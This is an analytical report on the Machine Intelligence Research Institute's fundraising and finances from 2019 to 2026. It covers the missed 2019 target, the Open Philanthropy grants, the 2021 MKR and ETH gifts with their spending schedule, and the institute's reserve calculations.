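# MIRI's pause in public fundraising, 2020 to 2025, and its return to donors

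## What MIRI is and how its finances are measured

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger it expects from AI systems smarter than humans. It made a public appeal for money at the end of 2017, 2018 and 2019. After the December 2019 appeal, it did not make another until December 2025. Between those two appeals, it relied on foundation grants, two very large gifts of cryptocurrency and its own savings, and continued to spend between $5 million and $8 million a year.

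Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in 2013, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The founders first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, according to a strategy update (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what the field now calls the alignment problem.

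Technical alignment research tries to find out how to build a very capable AI system that pursues the goals its makers intend, rather than unintended goals produced by the way they built it. MIRI (2019) described the task as learning to "aim" future general-purpose systems at known goals. Its staff approached it mainly through mathematics and computer science, with a theoretical programme called Agent Foundations from 2013 and a more engineering-heavy one from 2017. The 2017 programme had largely failed by the end of 2020. MIRI's short descriptions of itself give technical research as its main focus from 2000 until about 2022, but according to the longer history in the strategy update, it put most of its effort from about 2006 to 2012 into building communities of people interested in existential risk and clear reasoning. Since 2023 it has put policy and public communication first. It now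 has a communications team and a technical governance team, which researches how governments could write, monitor and enforce limits on AI development.

### Who pays for it

MIRI has had 4,813 contributors over its whole history, according to its *Top Contributors* page, last updated on 30 April 2026. The page lists the fewer than 200 who gave $5,000 or more and agreed to be named. The largest listed contributor is Open Philanthropy, which has given $15.9 million. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna mainly fund this grantmaker, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is second with $5.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaking programme mostly funded by Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, has given $3.4 million, and Tallinn has given another $1.6 million directly.

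That list omits the largest donor of the period before 2026, an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who gave $1.01 million in 2017 and, in 2021, tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million. Together with Open Philanthropy's money, that comes to about $32.5 million. The contributions MIRI reported for 2010 to 2024 add up to $61.6 million, based on the tax figures in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, so these two donors supplied roughly half.

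Winter fundraisers draw on a different group of several hundred much less wealthy donors. *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reported $951,817 from 348 donors, and a year later *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reported $601,120 from about 259. The campaigns brought in about 17% and 13% of total contributions in those calendar years. MIRI observed that one to four large donors strongly affected each year's fundraiser total, and that many of them gave only once or occasionally.

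This funding mix helps explain how MIRI could pause public fundraising for so long. Unlike a charity that depends on its winter appeal, MIRI could skip one as long as a foundation or a wealthy individual kept giving, but skipping appeals made it more dependent on a few decisions by other people.

### Campaigns, restrictions and matches

In this report, a formal fundraiser is a public campaign with a stated target and a closing date. MIRI's 2019 campaign, for example, aimed to raise $1 million by 31 December. A permanent donate page and an annual reminder of an upcoming matching event do not count, because they have neither a target nor a closing date.

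A time-restricted gift is a donation with a limit on how much the recipient can spend in each period. One example is the anonymous investor's 2021 gift of 3,001 MKR, a token that gave its holders votes in the lending project MakerDAO. MIRI owned all of the money from the start. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) states that MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 from 2025.

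A matching grant pays out only to the extent that other donors give the same amount. For the December 2025 campaign, SFF offered to match public donations to MIRI dollar for dollar, up to $1.6 million. If donors had given only $1 million, MIRI would have received $1 million from SFF and missed out on the other $600,000. In Facebook's matching on Giving Tuesday, a day of charitable appeals in late November or early December, donors to many charities compete for a common pool. In 2019 they used up a $7 million pool within 14 seconds.

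### Reserves and runway

Reserves are the money and investments an organisation holds to pay for future work. Runway turns them into time:

runway in years = reserves ÷ expected yearly spending

A hypothetical charity that holds $12 million and plans to spend $6 million next year has a runway of 12 ÷ 6 = 2 years. If the board decides to hire and raises next year's planned spending to $8 million, the runway falls to 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 years, even though the charity still holds $12 million.

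MIRI (2025) published this calculation when it returned to donors. It expected to end the year with $10 million if it raised nothing more, and its middle estimate for 2026 spending was $8 million, which gives a runway of 1.25 years. At the $7.1 million it expected to spend in 2025, the same reserves would last 1.4 years. MIRI wanted two years of spending in reserve, or $16 million, so it set a fundraising target of $6 million.

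How much runway is enough is a matter of judgement, and MIRI's target has risen. In 2019 it wanted 1.25 to 1.5 years, counting the $1 million it hoped to raise, and called this "exactly where we want to be". In 2025, before any donations came in, its runway was at the bottom of that range but $6 million short of its new two-year target. An organisation planning to hire has good reason to want a longer cushion, but "short of reserves" in 2025 describes a runway that would have met MIRI's 2019 target.

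The formula is also crude because it assumes that the organisation will receive no new income, will keep its spending level, and can spend every dollar it holds. The last assumption is false if some of that money is a time-restricted gift.

### Why net assets and quoted reserves differ

Most tax-exempt organisations in the United States must file a Form 990 with the federal tax authority each year, reporting their income, spending, assets, debts and the pay of their officers and top earners. ProPublica, a news organisation, publishes MIRI's figures back to 2010. For 2024, MIRI reported income of $1.5 million, spending of $6.5 million and net assets of $15.2 million.

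Net assets are everything an organisation owns minus everything it owes. They are only sometimes a good enough measure of reserves to divide by the budget. For example, near the end of 2024 MIRI (2024) projected year-end reserves of $16 million, but MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2024* (2025) contains at least three other figures that could be used as its reserves on the same date.

| MIRI at 31 December 2024 | $ million |
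|---|---|
| Cash, investments, cryptocurrency and donations due | 14.97 |
| Plus office lease, equipment, deposits and prepaid bills | 1.52 |
| Minus liabilities | 1.25 |
| Net assets | 15.24 |
| Part of net assets under donor restrictions | 6.25 |
| Financial assets minus all restricted money | 8.72 |

If MIRI spends $7 million a year, the top of the range it expected for 2025, its runway is 2.3 years based on the projected $16 million, 2.2 years based on net assets, and 1.2 years based on the $8.72 million in the last row.

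MIRI's liabilities make little difference between its total assets and its net assets. Most of what it owed was future rent, about $1.14 million, which was nearly offset by the right to use the same office, listed as an asset at $1.12 million. Neither entry is money that could be spent on salaries.

Restricted money matters far more. MIRI's accountants subtracted all $6.25 million of it to get the sum available within one year. That sum understates what MIRI could spend in 2025, because $5.59 million of the anonymous gift became spendable that year. Net assets are a closer measure. Two years earlier, though, net assets would have overstated what MIRI could spend in the coming year. MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2023* (2024) shows that at the end of 2022 donors had restricted $11.6 million of its $23.8 million in net assets, and that MIRI could not spend most of that restricted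 money until 2024 or later.

MIRI keeps most of its reserves in stocks and bonds. When their price rises and MIRI does not sell, it has an unrealised gain, which adds to net assets but does not count as income on Form 990. For 2024, MIRI reported a loss of $4,973,788 on the form, but its net assets fell by $4,415,687. The difference of $558,101 matches the year's unrealised gain to within a dollar. Subtracting each year's reported loss from the last balance therefore gives a wrong estimate of MIRI's savings whenever markets move.

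Accounting rules can also change the total. Until the end of 2024, MIRI valued its cryptocurrency at the price on the day of the gift, less any write-down. On 1 January 2025 it switched to market prices. MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025* shows that this switch added $201,261 to its net assets without any gift or sale.

The last mismatch comes from timing. MIRI booked $2.3 million in contributions and grants for all of 2025, but it says the December campaign alone raised $3.4 million, including the SFF match. At least $1.1 million of the campaign total must therefore be recorded in another year's accounts.

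### The order of events

MIRI accepted donations throughout the six years and stopped only its formal campaigns. Its donate page stayed open, and in both 2020 and 2021 it invited supporters to give through the Giving Tuesday match. MIRI first announced that it was dropping a campaign in its *November 2020 Newsletter*, more than five months before the cryptocurrency gifts of May 2021. Those gifts therefore prolonged the pause but did not start it, although in 2025 MIRI attributed the whole gap to generous support in "2020 and 2021".

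- 31 December 2019: MIRI closes its campaign at $601,120, against a target of $1 million.
- 23 October 2020: In MIRI's *October 2020 Newsletter* it announces a campaign for 29 November to 2 January.
- 30 November 2020: MIRI calls that campaign off. It gives its reasons on 21 December in *2020 Updates and Strategy*.
- 13 May 2021: MIRI announces the $15.6 million MKR gift and a gift from Buterin of 1,050 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network, worth $4.4 million.
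- 6 November 2021: MIRI again tells supporters that it will hold no formal fundraiser that year.
- 12 April 2024: In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, its first since July 2022, it tells readers that public communication and policy change are now its top priority.
- End of 2024: MIRI drops a fundraiser it had planned for that year.
- 1 December 2025: MIRI opens a campaign for $6 million. It closes on 31 December, with a final total of $3.4 million.
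- Early 2026: An anonymous donor offers $2.9 million in January, and Moskovitz gives $10 million shortly afterwards.
- 8 June 2026: MIRI makes both gifts public in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) and reports that, together with the campaign, they have roughly tripled its reserves.

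## The missed target of 2019 and the first year without an appeal

In December 2019 MIRI asked the public for $1 million to keep hiring. Salaries made up most of its costs, and its research team had grown by eight people in two years. A ninth was due in February, and MIRI expected to add around ten more by the end of 2021. The campaign raised $601,120, well below the totals of the previous two.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
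|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million | $500,000 and $1.2 million | $1 million |
| Raised | $2,504,625 | $951,817 | $601,120 |
| Donors | 358 | 348 | 259 or more |
| Share in cryptocurrency | 66% | about 6% | not published |
| Matching money | at least $300,000 | about $352,000 | at least $45,915 |
| MIRI's spending that year | $2.1 million | $3.7 million | $6.1 million |

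The 2018 figures come from MIRI's review of that campaign. The campaign's own page (MIRI, 2018) gives a total of $946,981 from 345 donors, which is why MIRI later quoted "$947k". The 2019 donor count is a minimum because MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one, and many more people than usual gave anonymously that year, perhaps because of new privacy laws. The drop from 348 to 259 therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the donors left.

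The miss was also partly due to how high MIRI set the target. In 2018 it had a lower target of $500,000, the gap between what it had already raised that year and its expected spending the next year, and a higher target of $1.2 million to keep pace with faster growth. Donations exceeded only the lower one. In 2019 MIRI set a single target, which the 2018 total would also have missed.

Falling $399,000 short shortened MIRI's runway only slightly. Raising the full $1 million would have given it its target of 1.25 to 1.5 years going into 2020, and it began the year with 1.2 to 1.4. If that range reflects the 2020 budget, which MIRI put at between $6.4 million and $7.4 million, then it held about $8.9 million. At its central estimate of $6.8 million a year, the missing $399,000 would have paid for about three weeks of work.

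The $8.9 million included $600,000 that MIRI expected from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on risks to human survival. MIRI received $300,000, as it disclosed when it announced the grant (MIRI, 2020). The $300,000 difference was three-quarters of the amount by which MIRI missed its 2019 target.

### MIRI's eight explanations

In its review of the campaign, MIRI listed eight factors that might have reduced donations, but said it did not know their relative strength. Its published totals are good enough for a rough test of three of them.

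One explanation was the price of cryptocurrency, especially ETH. Some donors had told MIRI that they were waiting for a better price before they gave again. This explains the fall after 2017 very well. Cryptocurrency supplied about $1.65 million of the 2017 total, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018), but only about $57,000 in 2018. That decrease is slightly larger than the fall in total donations between the two campaigns, so gifts in ordinary money must have risen a little. But low ETH prices explain almost none of the fall in 2019. Even if every cryptocurrency donor of 2018 had given nothing the next year, MIRI would have lost only about $57,000, and its total fell by about $350,000.

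Fewer matching offers explain much more of that second drop. MIRI took part in three matching events in 2018 and one in 2019. The largest of the three was the Double Up Drive, in which Dan Smith and other professional poker players matched gifts to a list of charities. MIRI reported that the drive matched $229,000 of donations to it, about two-thirds of the fall from 2018 to 2019. A smaller event, run by the company WeTrust, brought in ETH worth about $31,000 in 2018. The remaining event, Facebook's Giving Tuesday match, paid slightly more in 2019 ($45,915) than in 2018 ($40,072).

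MIRI's version of this explanation was that donors who care about leverage had less reason to give when fewer matches were on offer. But most of the drop seems to have been the loss of the matching money itself. Matching money of all kinds, including employers' schemes, made up about 37% of the 2018 total, so donors themselves gave roughly $600,000. In 2019, they gave at most $555,000, which is the total minus the Facebook match. That figure still includes employer matches, which MIRI did not publish for that year. If these came to $62,000, as in 2018, donors gave about $493,000. Their own giving therefore fell by between 7% and 18%, while the headline total fell by 37%.

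Most of what MIRI lost between 2018 and 2019 was other people's matching money, and the rest was its own supporters giving less. The split is not exact, because a match can draw in gifts that donors would otherwise have made elsewhere or later.

The third explanation that the figures can test is that MIRI relies on one to four large donors a year, so a bad year is sometimes just bad luck. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000, and only two gifts exceeded $50,000. In 2017 Vitalik Buterin gave $763,970, Christian Calderon gave $367,575, and Smith and two fellow poker players gave $300,000 in matching funds. Those gifts made up 57% of the 2017 total and equalled three-quarters of the fall between 2017 and 2019. Without them, the 2017 campaign would have raised about $1.07 million.

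These percentages can't be added together. The Buterin and Calderon gifts and the poker players' match all arrived in cryptocurrency, so the figures for low ETH prices, fewer matches and missing large donors count some of the same dollars. Three campaigns are also too few to show how much a total like this usually varies by chance. MIRI did not publish the largest gifts it received in 2018, so the large-donor test can't be run on the drop from 2018 to 2019, the one that most needs explaining.

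The remaining explanations depend on what individual donors did and why, which only MIRI's own records could show.

Changes to US tax law that took effect in 2018 had led some supporters to adjust the size and timing of their gifts. But the new rules already applied during the 2018 campaign, which did reasonably well, so they are a weaker explanation for the missed target in 2019. MIRI wondered whether a campaign that ran across the new year would help, since donors could then choose which tax year to give in. The campaign it announced in October 2020 was to run from 29 November to 2 January, which would have given donors that choice, but MIRI called it off before it could try the idea.

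When supporters asked whether to give now or later, MIRI's staff had also tended to favour giving now, so some people may have given in 2017 and 2018 what they would otherwise have given in 2019. Others had been earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary) and had since moved into direct work, influenced by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In either case, some regular donors would be missing from the 2019 list.

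Some donors may have thought that MIRI needed their money less. According to ProPublica's figures, its spending nearly tripled between 2017 and 2019 and exceeded MIRI's own 2019 forecast of $4.4 million to $5.5 million. A $5,000 gift was a much smaller share of the budget than in 2017, and a donor could reasonably suspect that MIRI had made its most valuable hires first.

### Secrecy and the donors

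The most contentious item on the list was MIRI's policy of keeping research private by default, under which staff published a result only after deciding it should be public. Several donors told MIRI that the policy made it hard for them to give. Some disagreed with it, while others did not object but felt they lacked the evidence to compare MIRI with other charities. MIRI acknowledged that the same concerns were prominent in a published review of that year's alignment research.

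There is a serious case for such a policy. A finding about how to align AI systems may also help people build dangerous ones sooner, and researchers who must publish to win donations have a reason to release it anyway. But outside donors cannot tell whether a team is withholding important results or has none, and a talented group can spend years on a dead end without anyone outside noticing. Hidden work also does nothing to attract new researchers to a field.

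Donors who judged MIRI only by what it published would have missed most of what they were paying for. Its staff had helped write *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on how a trained system might come to pursue goals of its own, and *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a paper on decision theory co-written by its executive director, Nate Soares. But MIRI warned that the public work it described was not meant to represent the whole.

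There is little evidence of how much money the policy cost MIRI. At least one longtime donor withheld a gift that December because of it, and also cited MIRI's large budget. The 2018 campaign raised over $900,000 just after MIRI announced the policy, but this is weak evidence that donors didn't mind, since they had not yet been through a year of silence. The modest drop in donors' own giving in 2019 puts a rough limit on how much existing supporters withdrew, but it doesn't account for large gifts that new donors considered and never made.

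The list omits disappointing research, although Soares had acknowledged in the appeal that progress in 2019 had been slower than expected. He had "a sense of steady progress", because he and his colleagues kept finding and clearing up their own confusions, but he had hoped for more exciting results by then. He still expected some "before too long". The slow progress gave donors who read the appeal a reason to hesitate besides tax and the price of ETH.

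### The grants of 2020

Within about two months, Open Philanthropy had more than made up for the shortfall by awarding MIRI $7,703,750 over two years. It was the largest grant MIRI had received up to then, and about 19 times the amount by which the campaign had missed its target. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020), a record kept by Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give, dates the award to February 2020.

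MIRI was also due about $1.06 million that year from a grant Open Philanthropy had made in 2019. The two amounts totaled about $8.76 million, or $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budget for those years. MIRI said this left it in an "unexpectedly good position" to grow.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons of MIRI's work much as it had before, and that it had based the size of the grant on the combined judgements of its committee for effective altruism support. Ordinary donors had complained that they could not see enough of the work to judge it, but this one grant was nearly twice what the campaigns of 2017, 2018 and 2019 had raised together.

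About $1.46 million of the grant was supposed to come from a new funder, Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Karnofsky (2019), in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, had announced that Delo would give Open Philanthropy around $5 million a year to distribute. US authorities then filed charges against BitMEX and several people involved with it, including Delo, as *Charges against BitMEX and cofounders* reported to the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy ended the partnership without ever receiving any of Delo's money. Moskovitz and Tuna paid his share, so MIRI lost no money, but the whole grant now came from one couple.

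Smaller grants followed, including $300,000 from BERI and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within the effective altruism movement. SFF gave $903,000 over the year, including $563,000 that MIRI announced in December.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $543,000 for MIRI, with Jaan Tallinn personally as the source. Neither organisation explains why this differs from MIRI's figure by $20,000. To choose the grants, six people, whom the fund calls recommenders, each estimated how much good further money would do at each applicant. The funders stated how far they wanted to defer to each recommender, and a spreadsheet combined these preferences with the estimates. The funders could then adjust the result.

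By December, MIRI (2020) counted $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from SFF and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy and SFF had together supplied 83% of the total.

### Why MIRI held no campaign

MIRI announced a winter campaign in October 2020 and called it off on 30 November. Three weeks later it explained that it had already received strong support that year and that its research programme was "in a transitional period". It still welcomed donations, but would wait to make its case to donors until its plans were more solid.

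"Transition" was a euphemism for a serious setback. Since 2017 MIRI had put its largest effort into finding a new basis for building AI systems that people could align. Developers train most modern systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors. The resulting systems are very hard to understand from the inside. MIRI hoped to find foundations that did not depend on gradient descent, along with parts of cognition that people could build transparently.

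Soares now wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Slow progress was part of the problem. He thought that alignment researchers were working to a deadline and should abandon a project moving too slowly to affect the first human-level AI systems.

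Some of the project's staff were leaving MIRI. Others tried to rescue parts of the project or moved to different experiments, and many, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Outside the project, Scott Garrabrant published a new mathematical framework for describing agents, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed one for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider. MIRI said it might next house several lines of research, commit to one new approach, or carry some of the old ideas into a later plan. It was also considering a move away from Berkeley.

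This made an appeal awkward. A year earlier, MIRI had asked for money to expand a team whose research it called worthwhile, if slow. Now the main research had stalled and part of the team was leaving. MIRI could have asked for unrestricted money to support the search for a new plan, as charities in transition sometimes do, but that would have required still more trust from donors, some of whom had already objected that they were giving without enough information.

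The claim of strong support also holds up, though less obviously than MIRI's list of grants suggests. The receipts on that list total about $6.4 million, and MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, partly because of the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. That would have left it about $1 million short, the size of the campaign it had just cancelled. But the final accounts on ProPublica show contributions of $7.6 million for 2020 and spending of $7.7 million, with enough investment income to produce a small surplus.

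MIRI ended the year with $9.56 million in net assets. It expected to spend $6 million to $7.5 million in 2021, so even without a campaign it had about 1.3 to 1.6 years of runway, which met the standard it had set in 2019. Open Philanthropy had also committed $4.38 million for 2021, although the year-end balance may already include some of that. A campaign as large as those of 2018 or 2019 would have added one to two months of runway.

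The money explains why MIRI could afford to skip an appeal, but it explains less well why MIRI changed its mind in November. The Open Philanthropy grant was by far the largest part of the support, and MIRI had known about it for months when it announced the campaign in October. Evidently MIRI did not think then that the grant made an appeal unnecessary.

Something else probably tipped the decision, most likely the research, though it may have been SFF's second award. The award was $563,000, almost as much as the whole 2019 campaign had raised. If MIRI heard about it in November, a month of fundraising would have looked like a lot of work for a sum it already had. MIRI did not say when it learned of the award, or when Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on the 2017 programme as their main focus, so the order of events in those five weeks is unknown.

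It is also unclear whether the missed target of 2019 influenced the decision to pause fundraising. MIRI did not list it among its reasons. It may have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a second miss, since most of the conditions it had blamed for the first were outside its control, but this is a guess that no document supports. MIRI wrote that it would return to donors once it had a plan, and it set no date.

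## The cryptocurrency gifts of May 2021

On 13 May 2021 MIRI announced two gifts of cryptocurrency that brought it almost $20 million. Its pause in public fundraising had begun more than five months earlier. The two gifts came to about a third of the contributions MIRI reported between 2010 and 2024.

The larger gift came from an anonymous investor and consisted of 3,001 MKR, the voting token of MakerDAO. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829, or about $5,196 each. In the announcement, MIRI described the donor as a long-time supporter who had given it $1.01 million in ETH in 2017. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) had reported that gift as its largest to date.

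MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, a page it has updated since the announcement, contradicts the announcement's account of this history. The page lists one anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021 and a different one who gave in 2017. The announcement is probably more reliable, since MIRI wrote it while it was dealing with the donor. The size and terms of the 2021 gift are the same either way.

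Vitalik Buterin's gift was a surprise. On 12 May he sent MIRI 1,050 ETH, which it valued at $4,378,159, or about $4,170 per ETH. MIRI ranked this as the third-largest contribution in its history, behind the MKR and Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant, and announced no restriction on spending it. (Buterin gave far more that year to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, in a donation of the joke cryptocurrency SHIB that MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026) puts at $500 million.)

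MIRI's net assets rose from $9.56 million at the end of 2020 to $29.61 million at the end of 2021. The increase of $20.05 million is almost exactly the value of the two gifts, so MIRI's other income and investment gains roughly covered its spending in 2021.

### The spending schedule

The table below compares how much of the MKR money the donor's time restriction released each year with how much MIRI spent. It uses ProPublica's figures for the first four years and MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025.

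| Year | Newly available from the gift | Still locked on 31 December | Share of MIRI's spending that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2,500,000 | $13,092,829 | 37% |
| 2022 | $2,500,000 | $10,592,829 | 47% |
| 2023 | $2,500,000 | $8,092,829 | 36% |
| 2024 | $2,500,000 | $5,592,829 | 38% |
| 2025 | $5,592,829 | $0 | 73% |

MIRI's lowest annual spending was $5.33 million, in 2022. Even then, the $2.5 million allowance covered a little under half of it, and MIRI needed $2.8 million from other sources. In each of the other three years with the same allowance, it needed more than $4 million from other sources.

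MIRI compared the arrangement to a multi-year grant. Both let the recipient know years ahead roughly what it can spend. But a foundation usually holds the later instalments of a grant, and it can lose the money or change its mind before paying them. MIRI had just seen an example of this with Ben Delo's share of the 2020 grant. MIRI already held the MKR donor's money, so nothing that later happened to the donor could stop the payments.

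The donor gave no public reason for the restriction. One plausible reason is to keep MIRI from growing too fast. The 2017 research programme had failed, and a donor who trusted MIRI's staff but had no new plan to judge might well have wanted them to spend slowly.

Another possible reason for the instalments is to make sure the organisation would still have money several years later. The large final instalment fits this reason better, since a donor who cared only about pace could have spread the gift evenly, at about $3.1 million a year. But if the donor and MIRI agreed on $2.5 million a year before the sale, the 2025 instalment may just be what was left over, which depended on the price of MKR.

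Holding back 36% of the gift until 2025 may also have made it less valuable. Nate Soares had argued that alignment research has a deadline, and if so, a dollar MIRI can't spend until 2025 is worth less than one it can spend in 2021.

In practice the limit never constrained MIRI. At the end of 2021 it had more than $15 million in net assets outside the locked part of the gift, about three times what it spent in 2022. It could have doubled its staff without touching the locked money. The schedule gave MIRI some certainty about later years. The $2.5 million allowance equalled about 63% of the $4.0 million it paid in salaries in 2021, so it could keep most of its staff, or hire new people, knowing that part of their pay was secure through 2024. But a budget that relied on the $5.6 million in 2025 would need a new source of money in 2026.

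### Selling the tokens

MIRI had already sold all 3,001 MKR when it announced the gift. It did not explain the decision at the time, but the sale is consistent with a general aim described in its later accounts. The *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024) states that MIRI tries to hold enough financial assets to pay its costs as they come due, and puts spare cash into liquid investments such as money market accounts and shares.

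The case for selling is strong even without hindsight. MIRI paid its staff in dollars, and the tokens were worth more than everything else it had owned at the end of 2020. Keeping them would have left about 62% of its money in the governance token of a single lending project. If a charity wouldn't spend all of a $15.6 million cash gift on MKR, it has little reason to keep a gift of MKR worth that much.

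The spending limit strengthened the case. MIRI could spend only $2.5 million a year until 2025, so it would have waited years to use the gain if the price had doubled. But if the price had collapsed, it could have lost the yearly payments the schedule was supposed to secure.

MIRI's accounts suggest that it sold the MKR quickly. At the time, MIRI recorded donated cryptocurrency at its price on arrival, so any fall before the sale appears as a loss. Its audited balance of time-restricted money at the end of 2022 was $11,085,297, which is $492,468 more than the announced schedule implies. The balance at the end of 2023 exceeds the schedule by exactly the same amount, as does the end-of-2024 balance in MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025). The most likely explanation is that the tokens were worth $16,085,297 when they arrived and lost 3% of their value before MIRI finished selling. MIRI's 2021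 tax return, which reported a loss of $495,133 on sales of assets, supports this. MKR soon lost more than half its value, so a fall of only 3% suggests that MIRI did not hold it for long.

MIRI must have sold Buterin's ETH in 2021, because it held none at the end of 2022 and sold only $6,712 of cryptocurrency during that year. If the MKR accounts for $492,468 of the 2021 loss, everything else accounts for less than $3,000.

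That is surprisingly little, given that ETH crashed a week after the gift. *Bitcoin, Ethereum, Dogecoin* (Hackett and Lambert, 2021) reported that ETH reached a record of $4,360 on 12 May, the day Buterin gave, then fell to $2,050 on 19 May and recovered to $2,750 by the next morning. At $2,750, MIRI would have sold the gift for $2.9 million and recorded a loss of about $1.5 million. Unless a gain on some other asset hid the loss, MIRI either sold within days or waited for prices to recover later that year.

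The MKR would have lost much of its value if held. According to CoinJournal's *MKR/USD*, the token reached a record of $6,228 on 3 May 2021 and traded below $2,300 on most exchanges in the following two months. The Daily Hodl's *Ethereum Creator Vitalik Buterin Sells All Remaining MKR Tokens After Two Years* (2023) reports that Buterin sold 500 MKR in September 2023 for about $580,000, or about $1,160 each. CoinTracking's *Maker (MKR)* lists the token's price at the end of each year.

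| Date | Price of one MKR | Value of 3,001 MKR |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | $584 | $1.8 million |
| 3 May 2021, the record | $6,228 | $18.7 million |
| MIRI's sale, by 13 May 2021 | $5,196 | $15.6 million |
| End of 2021 | $2,343 | $7.0 million |
| End of 2022 | $508 | $1.5 million |
| September 2023 | $1,160 | $3.5 million |
| End of 2023 | $1,724 | $5.2 million |
| End of 2024 | $1,495 | $4.5 million |

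MIRI would probably not have held every token until 2025, so it is fairer to assume that it sold them as it needed the money. If it had sold just enough to raise each year's $2.5 million, at the May price for 2021 and at the previous year-end price after that, it would have sold 481 tokens for 2021 and 1,067 for 2022. The 1,453 left at the end of 2022 would have been worth $738,000, less than a third of the allowance for 2023, with nothing for 2024 or 2025. In total it would have raised $5.7 million, which is $9.9 million less than it got.

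If MIRI had sold a fifth of the tokens in May 2021 and another fifth at each of the next four year-ends, it would have raised $6.8 million. It would have received about the same if the donor had kept the tokens and given MIRI a fifth of them each year. Instead, the donor gave all the tokens at once and restricted the spending, and MIRI chose to sell. Together, these choices were therefore worth about $9 million more than yearly gifts.

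Most of that $9 million was luck. Selling at once is a sensible rule because a charity can't predict prices, and it protected MIRI from price changes after the gift. But if the donor had given the same tokens on 1 January 2021, MIRI would have sold them for about $1.8 million and missed a ninefold rise over the next four months. The gift's dollar value depended on when the donor chose to give, which MIRI didn't control. The timing may not have been pure chance, since people are more likely to give away tokens when they have just made a lot of money on them.

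MIRI had not always followed this rule. In 2014 Jed McCaleb, the creator of the Ripple payment network, gave it about $500,000 in the network's currency, XRP. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* reported that this was MIRI's largest gift up to then and that MIRI did not plan to convert it to dollars straight away. MIRI reported a loss of $129,329 on sales of assets that year, its only such loss in the decade before 2021. The figure covers all its asset sales, so the loss may not have come from the XRP. At the end of 2025 MIRI also still held 979,542 Stellar Lumens, another cryptocurrency, worth $196,383, which was too little to matter to its budget.

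### Why a campaign looked small

The MKR sale raised 26 times as much as the 2019 campaign, and the two gifts together raised 33 times as much. Buterin's gift alone was larger than the 2017, 2018 and 2019 campaigns combined. The $2.5 million yearly allowance nearly equalled the total for 2017, MIRI's best campaign up to then. At MIRI's 2021 rate of spending, the two gifts covered almost three years of work, compared with about a month for a campaign the size of 2019's.

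This comparison doesn't quite justify skipping a campaign. A $600,000 donation buys the same amount of research whether or not the charity already has $20 million. Campaigns are also cheap. In 2025, when MIRI held one again, it reported spending $86,223 on fundraising for the whole year, including estimated staff time. At that cost, a repeat of the disappointing 2019 result would still have brought in about $7 for every dollar spent.

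A better argument for skipping the fundraiser is that someone with $1,000 to give to AI safety in late 2021 could choose among several organisations, many of which had much less money than MIRI. To ask for that $1,000 in good conscience, MIRI would have had to believe it could do more with the money than those organisations could. It could have tried to make that case, but this would have been hard because it already had years of spending in reserve and no settled research plan.

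### The drawbacks of windfalls

When MIRI announced the gifts, it expressed gratitude and did not discuss any drawbacks. It had acknowledged some earlier, and it later returned to one.

The drawback MIRI acknowledged most openly is its dependence on cryptocurrency prices, which it had already listed among its explanations for missing its 2019 target. In 2026 it wrote that donors linked to cryptocurrency had historically given it substantial support in boom years, and suggested that the weak market of late 2025 might have reduced such gifts to its December campaign. The collapse in cryptocurrency donations between its 2017 and 2018 campaigns fits this pattern. Five of the twelve donors it lists as having given at least $500,000 are cryptocurrency investors or founders.

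Rising prices did not reliably bring in money. CoinTracking's figures imply that bitcoin's price more than doubled in both 2023 and 2024. Contributions to MIRI fell in both years, to $1.2 million and then to about $596,000, the lowest figure in its tax returns since at least 2010. MIRI wasn't running campaigns in those years and may have missed gifts that an appeal would have brought in, but the gifts of May 2021 also arrived without a campaign. A boom seems to make very large gifts possible but not likely, because they depend on what a few people decide.

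MIRI had also acknowledged this dependence on a few people, but in its 2019 review it cited the dependence to explain a bad year, not as a risk to its budget. The dependence grew much greater in 2021, when two people gave almost four-fifths of the year's contributions.

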